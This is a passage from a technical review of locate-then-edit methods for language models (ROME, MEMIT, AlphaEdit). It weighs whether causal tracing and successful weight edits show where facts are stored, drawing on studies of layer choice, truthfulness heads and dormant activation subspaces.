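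The edit replaces one layer's response, and the new response only has to outweigh what the rest of the model contributes. ROME finds the required strength automatically, because it tunes $v_*$ on the output of the whole model. If only these two answers competed, a score of 2 against 0.9 would give "Paris" a probability of 75%, and reaching 95% would take a score of about 3.8. The search would reach that score by settling on a larger vector, without any information about which layers it had to outweigh. The masks that Holmov and colleagues trained suggest that real edits often leave the old fact in place.

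### CounterFact

Meng and colleagues tested their edits on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts. They used false facts because earlier benchmarks often included new facts to which the model already assigned a high probability. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It contains the prompt to edit, two paraphrases such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten prompts about neighbours, other organizations that are based in Ankara.

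Efficacy is the percentage of edited prompts on which the new object is more probable than the original. The paraphrase score is the same percentage for the paraphrases. The neighborhood score is the percentage of prompts about the neighbors on which the original object remains more probable than the new one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a single low score lowers it sharply.

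The researchers tested edits to GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records, making one edit at a time. They compared ROME with fine-tuning one layer's MLP weights, both with and without a limit on how far each weight could move. They also compared it with an editing method based on Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons, and with MEND, which trains a second network to propose weight changes.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Overall |
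|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Fine-tuning inserted the fact but also changed the answers about neighboring subjects. Constrained fine-tuning left most of those answers intact but often failed on paraphrases. The knowledge-neuron method barely changed any answers. ROME did well on all three tests, and its neighborhood score was only 2.7 points below that of the unedited model. On GPT-J, it scored 99.9 for inserting the fact, 99.1 on paraphrases and 78.9 on neighboring subjects.

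An efficacy of 100% means only that the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in every test case, and that probability could still be low. With ROME, however, the difference was large, averaging 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and 62.7 on paraphrases.

The paraphrase score is a weaker test than it may seem. "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Needle is located in the city of" produce identical activity at "Needle", so the edited module adds the same vector in both cases. The score tests whether later layers turn that vector into "Paris" under the new wording. When other text precedes the name, it also tests whether the key still matches. The neighborhood score tests whether other subjects have sufficiently different keys. Neither score measures the edit's effect on other facts about the same subject.

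Text generated after an edit shows some effects on those other facts. After an edit placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that its surroundings include Loch Lomond. After another made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The researchers call this kind of damage to what the model produces about the edited subject "essence drift". They also asked 15 volunteers to compare texts for 50 edits. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text more consistent with the new fact as they were to rate text from constrained fine-tuning more consistent, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

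### Editing at every layer and token

Meng and colleagues then repeated the edits at different layers, taking the key from different tokens of the prompt. The edits worked best at the subject's last token, where generalization and specificity both peaked in the middle layers, with generalization highest at layer 18. Edits that used earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, affected other subjects, or both. On average, the best place to edit was within the early site that tracing had found, but the averages don't show whether the two locations also match for individual facts.

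The researchers also edited attention weights at layer 33, near the centre of the late site. After an attention edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model completed the prompt used for the edit with "Rome", but when asked what the tower is, it still called it a symbol of France. After the same change was made with ROME, the model called the tower the symbol of Rome and placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica. The researchers took this as support for their view that MLP modules and late attention play different roles.

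That comparison changes both the location of the edit and the method, because the attention edit used constrained fine-tuning instead of ROME's update. Constrained fine-tuning also generalized poorly on MLP weights, with a paraphrase score of 48.7, so the method may explain much of the failure at layer 33. The main comparison in CounterFact has a similar weakness. Its two fine-tuning baselines on GPT-2 XL edited layers 1 and 0, chosen in a search for good settings, while ROME edited layer 18. ROME's lead therefore reflects differences in both method and location. Only the sweep over layers and tokens holds the method fixed.

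### From successful edits to stored facts

The case for the hypothesis rests on how these results fit together. Tracing singled out the middle MLP modules at the subject's last token. Under the hypothesis, these modules store a fact as a key that identifies the subject and a value that carries its properties. ROME's update follows from that format and, unlike MEND, needs no training on examples of edits. If the hypothesis were badly wrong about the format or location, one would expect ROME to share the other methods' failures. An edit that taught the model only a string of words would fail on paraphrases, and one that merely made "Paris" more likely would fail on neighbours. ROME largely avoided both problems, and it worked best at the location identified by tracing. Meng and colleagues concluded that they had an accurate understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored,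 but also *how*".

The agreement between the two kinds of intervention is better evidence than either would be alone, and it would be hard to explain if the middle layers at "Needle" had nothing to do with the answer. But the paper draws two different conclusions from it. The introduction reports that middle-layer MLP modules "can store" factual associations, which the edits do show. The section on the sweep aims to confirm that facts are "indeed stored" there, which is a stronger claim about what training did. The worked example fits only the first claim, because the edited layer holds "Paris" and controls the answer, while most of the original support for "Seattle" came from other layers.

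Meng and colleagues state several limits of ROME. It edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction, from subject to object. They present it as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update models. They didn't study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and they say they don't fully understand the vectors that represent a subject's properties. They also warn that even after a successful edit, a model will guess plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence.

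### MEMIT

A few months later, the same group addressed the first limit in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022). The paper introduced MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once and spreads each over several layers. For GPT-J, the group chose layers 3 to 8, where severing the MLP modules clearly changed the traces.

MEMIT first finds the hidden state at the last of these layers that would produce the new object. It then works upward from layer 3. The first layer supplies a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. In each layer, the update for a batch of new keys $K_1$ is

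$$\Delta = R K_1^T \,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

where $R$ holds the gaps between the desired and current outputs, and $C_0$ stands for the old associations, with a weight that the researchers set. MEMIT doesn't force the new associations to hold exactly. It trades errors on new facts against errors on old ones. In the worked example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, this update would move the output for $k_*$ only halfway to its target, to (1.3, 0.4).

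The researchers made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. MEMIT scored 98.9 for efficacy, 88.6 for paraphrases and 73.7 for neighbours. ROME, applied one fact after another, did well up to 10 edits but had begun to degrade by 32. After 10,000 edits, it scored 50.2, 50.4 and 50.2 on the same three tests. A model that chose at random between the two objects would score 50 on each.

MEMIT's success fits the idea that middle layers accumulate a subject's properties together. MEMIT splits each edit evenly among those layers because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make edits more robust. Its success therefore doesn't show how training divided a fact among the layers.

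### Locate-then-edit methods in 2026

The locate-then-edit family of methods began with ROME and MEMIT, and much of the later work is on keeping a model usable after a long series of edits. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), ROME kept an efficacy of 100% on successive edits until the model suddenly collapsed. Before the collapse, scores on neighbouring facts had declined steadily under both ROME and MEMIT.

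Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed a remedy that has become a standard point of comparison. They restrict each update to directions that the keys of preserved facts don't use, known as the null space of those keys. In the worked example, suppose the key (1, 0) must keep its output. The update may then act only through the second coordinate, which gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1.75\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

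This matrix still sends (0.6, 0.8) to (2, 0) but leaves (1, 0) unchanged. If a second, independent key also needed protection, no direction would remain for the edit. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but the number of directions available for edits is still limited. Few are completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat directions with very little activity as free.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit had a reported efficacy of 98.9%, against 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. Suresh and Hariharan tested the method again in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They obtained 99.3% in the same setting and closely matched the original paraphrase and neighborhood scores, but they couldn't reproduce the original text-quality scores. After repairing a suspected fault in the generation code, they still got incoherent text from the edited models and couldn't tell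 whether the code or the edits caused the remaining problem.

The method also transferred unevenly to models that Fang and colleagues hadn't tested. It reached 99.8% on Qwen2.5 3B but only 48.9% on Phi-3, where the unedited model already scored 46.4%, and 45.3% on Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales each MLP module's output before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this breaks the assumption that an edit passes straight into the stream. When they continued past 2,000 edits, efficacy fell to chance level in every model by 5,000:

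| Model | Efficacy after 2,000 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

GPT-J's recovery is hard to believe. If the last score covers all 10,000 edits, at least 95% of the first 5,000 must have succeeded by then, although fewer than half had succeeded after 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan do not settle whether the recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation. General ability also suffered. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1.

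Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, attribute much of this fragility to making edits in sequence. They express ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit as versions of one objective that balances new associations against old ones. ROME gives all the priority to the new facts, and AlphaEdit gives it to the preserved ones. On Llama 3 8B, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits made one at a time, while computing all the edits together still worked at 10,000. They then derived a sequential update that gives the same matrix as the joint calculation. With it, Qwen3 8B gave the new object as its first choice for 91.3% of 10,000 CounterFact edits, but for only 49.0% of paraphrases. Its locality score, which measures whether answers to unrelated prompts stay the same, was only 11.3% after the first 1,000 edits and 8.8% after all 10,000.

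Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, compared weight editing with retrieval, a simpler approach that keeps new facts in an external store and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. Their retrieval baseline did better than every weight-editing method in all the conditions they tested, and the weight edits consistently damaged the models' core abilities.

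These failures weaken the case for using locate-then-edit to maintain a model's knowledge, but they are poor evidence against the 2022 hypothesis. Every rank-one update also shifts the outputs for keys that overlap with the edited one, as it did for (1, 0) in the example. Thousands of these shifts could ruin a matrix whether or not training had stored the facts there.

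## Do edits work best in the layers where tracing places the fact?

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing results averaged over many facts, and the best layer for edits was within the early site. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison one fact at a time. If tracing shows where a model stores a particular fact, edits to that fact should work better in layers with a strong tracing effect. They found almost no relationship between the strength of the tracing effect and the success of the edit.

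### A comparison on 652 facts

The study used GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and about a tenth of CounterFact. The researchers kept only facts that GPT-J already knew, meaning the correct object appeared in the first 36 tokens it generated after the prompt. About a third of the prompts passed, which left 652 facts.

They traced each fact by restoring MLP outputs in windows of five layers, and for each layer they took the largest effect at any token. To make facts comparable, they divided the indirect effect by the total effect:

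$$\text{fractional tracing effect} = \frac{\mathrm{IE}}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

A value of 0 means restoration did not change the correct answer's probability, and a value of 1 means it brought that probability back to its original level. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 on a clean prompt about the Space Needle and 0.001 on the noisy version. A restoration that raised it to 0.462 would have a fractional effect of 0.5.

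They then edited each fact with ROME at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, one layer at a time. The rewrite score measures how far an edit raises the probability of the new object, as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{\mathbb{P}_{\text{edited}}[o^*] - \mathbb{P}[o^*]}{1 - \mathbb{P}[o^*]}$$

If an edit raises "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is about 0.99.

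At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. Facts with stronger tracing effects at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Many facts also had their strongest effect outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, with some peaking in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. (The study counts layers from 1, so its range of 4 to 9 is the one that the MEMIT paper calls 3 to 8.)

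Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict rewrite scores from the choice of layer and the tracing effect. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

### What the 94.7% measures

Most of that figure probably comes from the last layer alone, rather than from some middle layers being much better to edit than others. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. ROME writes its change at the subject's last token, and no attention follows the last layer's MLP module to carry the change to the end of the prompt, so an edit there can hardly affect the answer unless the prompt ends with the subject. If scores were 0.98 at eight layers and 0 at the ninth, their standard deviation would be about 0.31. The regression errors in the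 paper imply a standard deviation of about 0.32, so failure at layer 28 could account for nearly all of the variation.

High scores elsewhere also leave little variation for tracing to explain. At layer 6 the average score was 99%, and a correlation is a weak test when most scores are near the maximum.

For ROME, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in paraphrase scores, which measure how well edits generalize. Tracing alone explained 0.1%, and the two together explained 30.3%. When the researchers averaged the rewrite, paraphrase and neighborhood scores, the average had a somewhat negative relationship with tracing at most layers.

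The results were similar for GPT-2 XL and for ZSRE, a dataset of factual questions. They were also similar with ten-layer tracing windows, with tracing effects measured only at the subject's last token, and with a different localization method that sets MLP outputs to zero.

If every layer held part of a fact, no layer would be the wrong place to edit it. The researchers therefore looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these, adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%.

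### Editing problems that resemble tracing

Tracing restores the true answer on a damaged prompt, whereas a CounterFact edit inserts a false answer on an intact one. This difference might have hidden a real connection between where tracing places a fact and where edits work best, so Hase and colleagues devised four other editing problems. In one of their examples, the ordinary edit makes the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden instead of Spain.

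- Tracing reversal makes the model give, on the normal prompt, the answer it gave when noise hid the university's name.
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact amplification raises the probability of "Spain" even further.
- Fact forcing raises the probability of "Spain" on a prompt in which noise hides the university's name.

They tried each problem with ROME, with MEMIT spread over five layers, and with constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers. In the table, the first number is the percentage of variance in rewrite scores that the choice of layer explains, and the second is how much the tracing effect adds to that percentage.

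| Problem | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edit | 75.6 + 0.2 | 77.5 + 0.2 | 94.7 + 0.1 | 67.7 + 0.1 |
| Tracing reversal | 6.7 + 0.0 | 75.1 + 0.1 | 29.4 + 1.5 | 21.2 + 0.6 |
| Fact erasure | 64.3 + 0.3 | 69.8 + 0.2 | 85.7 + 0.0 | 92.5 + 0.0 |
| Fact amplification | 38.3 + 1.0 | 42.4 + 1.1 | 88.0 + 0.0 | 90.5 + 0.1 |
| Fact forcing | 69.7 + 2.7 | 63.4 + 3.2 | 42.2 + 0.3 | 34.5 + 0.9 |

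Fact forcing is most similar to tracing because it uses the same noisy input and is also meant to restore the true answer. The researchers attribute the stronger relationship to the noise. Amplification has the same target as forcing but uses a clean prompt, and tracing added much less there. A plausible reason is that noise removes the subject, so both the restored activation and the edit have to supply information the model is missing. On a clean prompt, that information is already present, and the edit has to add to it or overcome it.

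Even with forcing, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, and only for fine-tuning. Editing an early-to-middle layer was still the best policy, wherever tracing placed the individual fact. Forcing also has little practical use, since people don't need models to recall facts about unreadable names.

The erasure test counts a fact as erased when "Spain" becomes improbable, but an edit in another layer can also cause this by suppressing the answer without removing the fact. This weakens the erasure result, which looks more damaging because knowing where a model stores a fact should help remove it.

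### Why a layer can be easy to edit without holding the fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what other layers contribute. Information accumulates in the residual stream, so a strong enough signal for "Paris" at layer 6 can outweigh support for "Seattle" added at layers 16 to 20. Because ROME finds the necessary strength automatically, a fact that needs a large change can get as high a rewrite score as one that needs a small change.

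They summarize the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to the original conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact equally well. That conjecture predicts that edits will succeed at many layers, wherever tracing places the fact. But the GPT-J results go beyond it, because ROME also averaged more than 96% at layers 1 and 25, well outside the middle.

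Hase and colleagues have a reservation about their own explanation. They think it should matter where information enters, because later layers depend on suitable input from earlier ones and a transformer generally works badly if its layers are swapped. For this they cite the same BERT study that Meng and colleagues cite for the opposite point, that the order of middle layers hardly matters. The reservation is not decisive, because ROME fits a new vector to the layer it is editing rather than moving one unchanged from another layer. Two layers can therefore be equally editable even if neither could perform the other's normal function.

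Tracing identifies which activations carry information towards the answer in a particular run, while editing tests where a change to the weights can alter the answer. The two methods can therefore point to different layers for the same fact and both be correct.

The study therefore refutes the assumption that tracing a fact shows which layer to edit. It also weakens the argument that successful edits confirm the layers found by tracing, since edits succeed about as well in layers where the trace is weak. It doesn't contradict the mediation claim, because activations at the early site still restore the answer. It also doesn't contradict the finding that ROME works better at the subject's last token than at other tokens, although Hase and colleagues note that nobody had tested this correspondence fact by fact.

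The storage claim is harder to judge. The paper often describes a strong tracing effect as showing where a fact "is stored", but tracing measures only how an activation can affect the answer. If tracing points to the wrong layers, the true storage location might still predict where edits work best. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that remove knowledge from models, notes that nobody knows independently which weights of an ordinary model hold a fact, so comparing localization methods shows only whether they agree.

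### Layer choice in newer models

Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026), which proposes a new editing method, traced six versions of three model architectures and edited the six consecutive layers with the largest combined tracing effect. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the effect peaked at layer 4, and the method edited layers 2 to 7. The original result on GPT-J shows that tracing doesn't identify the layer to edit for an individual fact. Because the trace here is averaged over facts, it could still identify a good layer for the model as a whole.

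In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested how much editing improves when the layer is chosen separately for each fact. They used a refined version of ROME to edit GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B at every layer. On the CounterFact dataset, choosing the best layer for each fact gave a rewrite accuracy of 100% in all three models, while the best single layer gave 98.7% in GPT-2 XL, 99.95% in Llama 2 and 100% in Gemma 3. The gap was larger on WikiBio. There, the best single layer reached 82.6% in GPT-2 XL and 85.4% in Gemma 3, while choosing a layer for each fact reached 89.0% and 93.0%. Layers chosen by tracing reached only 68.9% and 68.2%.

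The best layer also depends on the measure. On CounterFact, GPT-2 XL gave the new object most reliably after edits at layer 18, the layer Meng and colleagues had used. Its unrelated answers were most stable after edits at layer 47 (the last layer, counting from 0), as one would expect if an edit there barely affects anything. Hase and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-J, where edits in later layers were generally better at preserving the model's other descriptions of the edited subject, while edits in earlier layers did better on the remaining measures.

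Datta and colleagues propose choosing the layer from gradients, which measure how the model's error on an answer responds to small changes in the weights. For layer $L$, with weights $\theta_L$, they compute

$$S_L = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(p_i, o_i) \cdot \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(p_i, o_i^*)$$

where $\ell(p, o)$ is the model's error on answer $o$ to prompt $p$. The sum runs over a small sample of planned edits, and they choose the layer with the highest score after excluding outliers. They show that a higher score lowers an upper limit on the weight change needed to insert the new answer, at least for small changes. With the refined ROME, this choice beat tracing on rewrite accuracy in GPT-2 XL, by 95.9% to 94.2% on CounterFact and by 74.8% to 68.9% on WikiBio. Tracing still did better than picking layers at random.

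This method doesn't need to find where the old fact is stored. A positive score means the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so a small step that makes "Paris" more likely also makes "Seattle" more likely. The score therefore identifies layers where answers are easy to change, which supports distinguishing layers that are good to edit from layers that hold the fact.

Agreement between tracing and editing also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* moved a four-layer editing window through two diffusion models and compared average edit success with average tracing effects. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked well in later layers after tracing effects had fallen. Noise in the trace is unlikely to explain the low correlation in Dream, because two other localization methods agreed closely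 with tracing in both models. The high correlation in LLaDA is compatible with the GPT-J result, because it compares layers using averages over many facts rather than testing whether tracing predicts the best layer for each fact.

Because of this variation, the paper chose which layers to edit by testing edits in different layers. Edits worked best in layers 1 to 4 of Llama 3 8B, 7 to 10 of Qwen2.5 7B, and 4 to 7 of both LLaDA and Dream. Dream began training from the weights of Qwen2.5, so even closely related models can differ in where edits work best.

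For some editing methods, the choice of layers hardly matters. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses a trained network to propose weight changes in Gemma 3. Edits to the last three layers succeeded 94.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% for layers chosen by tracing and 96.0% for layers chosen separately for each input. The differences were larger on one of its seemingly stricter measures of generalization, where the scores were 70.9%, 75.0% and 76.3%, in the same order.

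### Choosing the site by how the model looks up facts

Guo, Syed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that localization can help with editing if it identifies the right step of the computation. They distinguish fact lookup, in which MLP modules add a subject's properties to the residual stream, from extraction, in which later components turn those properties into an answer. Methods such as causal tracing score a component by its effect on the output, so they can favour extraction components. Editing those components may leave the fact available to other kinds of prompt.

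The study used Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. One task was to change the sport each model associates with 16 or 64 athletes, drawn from a dataset of 1,567 who play basketball, baseball or American football. To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations at each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma 7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models. The researchers treated the MLP modules in those layers as the lookup site.

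CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so for this dataset the researchers first identified components that directly affect the answer's score and treated these as the extraction step. They then altered the signals from MLP modules to those components and selected the modules whose signals had the largest effect.

They edited by fine-tuning only the chosen components, and for the main comparisons they gave the lookup, traced and random sets the same number of parameters. All the sites worked about equally well on the prompts used for editing, which agrees with Hase and colleagues, but they differed on harder tests. On multiple-choice questions about the edited athletes, lookup edits beat the other localization methods by more than 40% in getting the model to choose the new sport. Lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice questions for CounterFact.

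In another test, the researchers retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at traced sites recovered as much as 63% of the original answers, compared with about 20% for models edited at lookup sites. However, editing the whole model or random components did about as well as editing lookup sites. In the corresponding CounterFact test, no model recovered more than 7% of the original answers, so the test couldn't distinguish the methods.

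In a related experiment, researchers tried to make the models forget every basketball player's sport. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models still gave the correct sport, so lower is better.

| Components trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP modules | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| Components chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 |
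| All MLP modules | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 |

The lookup site did best on multiple choice, but it beat training the whole model by much less than it beat the traced components. Much of its lead over the traced components therefore comes from how badly they did. The random components are a poor baseline because training them barely removed the answers even on the original prompt. Their learning rate was tuned for the traced components, and Guo and colleagues report that the best rate depends strongly on which site is trained.

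The comparison also doesn't directly test the layers that ROME or MEMIT would use. For one set of 16 CounterFact edits, the traced components included 36.4% of the lookup parameters, 30% of the parameters in the extraction heads and 30% of those in the extraction MLP modules. The lookup layers are close to the original early site. In Llama 3 8B they are layers 2 to 8 for the athletes, nearly the same range that *Moir* selected by tracing Llama 3.1 8B. The results thus support a role for early-to-middle MLP modules, though they count against the study's way of using tracing to choose components.

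They are also better evidence for storage than success on a single prompt, because an edit that changes the source of a fact should affect every way of asking for it. But changing the subject's representation in early layers could have the same effect if all later routes read from that representation, wherever the model stores the fact. The study's baselines don't include other components at matching depths, which would help to tell these explanations apart. Guo and colleagues found attention heads beyond layer 2 that affected the representation of an athlete's sport, but left them out of the lookup site because earlier work had assigned fact lookup mainly to MLP modules.

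## Does a successful edit show that the edited place holds the behaviour?

A successful edit is evidence that a layer holds a fact only if the edit would have been less likely to succeed in a layer that doesn't hold it. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the edited layer holds the fact and $E$ the success of the edit. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

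The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If edits work almost everywhere, the ratio is close to 1, and a successful edit hardly changes the odds.

The GPT-J edits by Hase and colleagues give a rough idea of how strongly a successful edit supports the hypothesis that the edited layer holds the fact. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Suppose these were success rates, and layer 6 held the facts while the other layers didn't. Leaving out the last layer, the likelihood ratio for a successful edit would be at most 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 50.8%. A failed edit would be more informative, because its chance would be 1% at layer 6 and up to 4% at the others. It could count against the hypothesis by as much as four to one.

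This calculation is only an illustration, because the rewrite score doesn't count successes and nobody knows which layers hold each fact. Hase and colleagues also tuned ROME at layer 6 and limited its rewrite score there to at most 99%, so that the other measures wouldn't suffer too much. But the calculation shows that the original argument needs a comparison with the same edit in places where researchers have no reason to expect the fact to be stored.

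### Truthfulness in random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made such a comparison for a different behaviour. They wanted to make Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model derived from Llama 7B, answer questions truthfully, and they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions.

They first repeated an earlier method, inference-time intervention. For each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, they trained a probe to predict from the head's activations whether the model had read a true or a false answer. They took the 16 heads with the most accurate probes as the candidate site. The intervention adds a fixed vector to each chosen head's output as the model writes. The vector points from the head's average activation for false answers to its average for true ones. They scored the answers for truthfulness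 multiplied by informativeness, because a model could otherwise score well with uninformative answers.

Editing the 16 chosen heads improved truthfulness much more than editing 16 random sets of 16 heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). Editing random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads are special.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vector with the best edit they could find for each set of heads. They trained the edit on pairs of answers so that true answers became more probable relative to false ones. If $z$ contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer and $W$ is the matrix that writes them into the residual stream, the edit adds

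$$(a \cdot z)\, W b$$

to the stream. The vector $b$ determines what the edit writes, and $a$ determines how strongly it writes for a given input. Both come from training, and setting $b$ to zero outside the chosen heads confines the edit to them. Like ROME, this is a rank-one change to a weight matrix.

As a benchmark, the researchers also trained an edit that could use every head. The optimized edit at the 16 chosen heads did about as well as this benchmark, but so did many optimized edits at random heads, including the sets that had seemed useless before. The researchers then tried 24 random single heads and found five at which an edit matched the benchmark. None of the five had a high probing accuracy.

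The simple intervention had made the chosen heads look special because the heads were chosen and the edit was designed using the same activations. A probe is accurate on a head if the head's activations for true and false answers are easy to separate. In such a head, the difference between the two average activations is also a reliable direction for an edit. In other heads, the estimated direction can be mostly noise, so the edit can fail even if a better one would work there.

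The single-head result also shows that a successful edit does little to narrow down the location. Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 heads holds truthfulness, an edit there is certain to work, and edits work in 5 of every 24 other heads. A successful edit at one head then raises the chance that this head holds truthfulness from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 214. These odds are very rough because only 24 heads were tested.

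On multiple-choice questions, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers, optimized edits did work slightly better at the chosen heads than at random ones. Wang and Veitch suggest that the chosen heads might matter more for what the model "knows" than for what it writes, but they don't regard the result as rigorous evidence of localization in that sense either.

The experiment has two possible weaknesses. As Wang and Veitch describe it, the restriction to chosen heads applies to $b$ but not to $a$, so an edit that writes through a single head can still read from the others in its layer. The benchmark changes only attention weights, so training the whole model might do better.

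Applying the result to facts requires more caution. Truthfulness affects answers on every topic, and a model may have many places where a small change can shift it. A factual edit has to change one answer about one subject, and the experiment has no equivalent of CounterFact's neighborhood test. It also concerns attention heads, whereas the 2022 hypothesis concerns MLP modules. Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits alone can't provide evidence for localization, whatever the behaviour. Their example shows that even a near-optimal edit at a very small site can be uninformative. How informative an edit is in another case depends on how well the same method works at other sites, and for facts in GPT-J the layer comparison leads to much the same conclusion.

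### Dormant pathways

An explanation of why edits to MLP modules work in so many layers comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They studied a finer form of activation patching that replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Let $k_A$ and $k_B$ be a module's neuron activity on two prompts, and let $v$ be a vector of length 1. Patching from A into B gives

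$$k_B + (v \cdot k_A - v \cdot k_B)\, v$$

Even if this makes the model answer prompt B as if it were prompt A, $v$ may not carry the relevant information. Makelov and colleagues show that the patch can also succeed when $v$ combines two directions that don't help produce the unedited model's answer. One is disconnected, meaning that the activation along it differs between the prompts but has no effect later in the model. The other is dormant, meaning that the activation along it would affect later layers but hardly varies in normal use. Patching along their sum uses the difference in the disconnected direction to change the activation along the dormant one.

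Their toy example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged. The last column below shows a run on input 1 in which the hidden activations' component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ is replaced with its value from a run on input 5. This direction weights the first two units equally.

| | Weight to output | Input 1 | Input 5 | Input 1 after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
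| Second unit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Third unit | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Output | | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The patched network returns 5, as if its input had changed. But the first unit has no connection to the output, the second is always zero in normal use, and the patch doesn't change the third, which carries the signal.

MLP modules have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, the module's second weight matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in a task where the model completes "John gave a book to" with the other name in the sentence. They used training to find a direction in the layer-8 MLP module that seemed to carry the order of the names, though earlier work had found that this module contributes little to the task. For comparison, they found a similar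 direction in the residual stream. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured by logit difference. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP module | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by training | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
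| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP module, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and replacing the whole activation slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, where "disconnected" means ignored by the heads that copy the name, all three patches worked. The researchers could even find an effective direction in the MLP module after replacing its weights with random numbers, so finding one there can't be evidence of anything the module learned.

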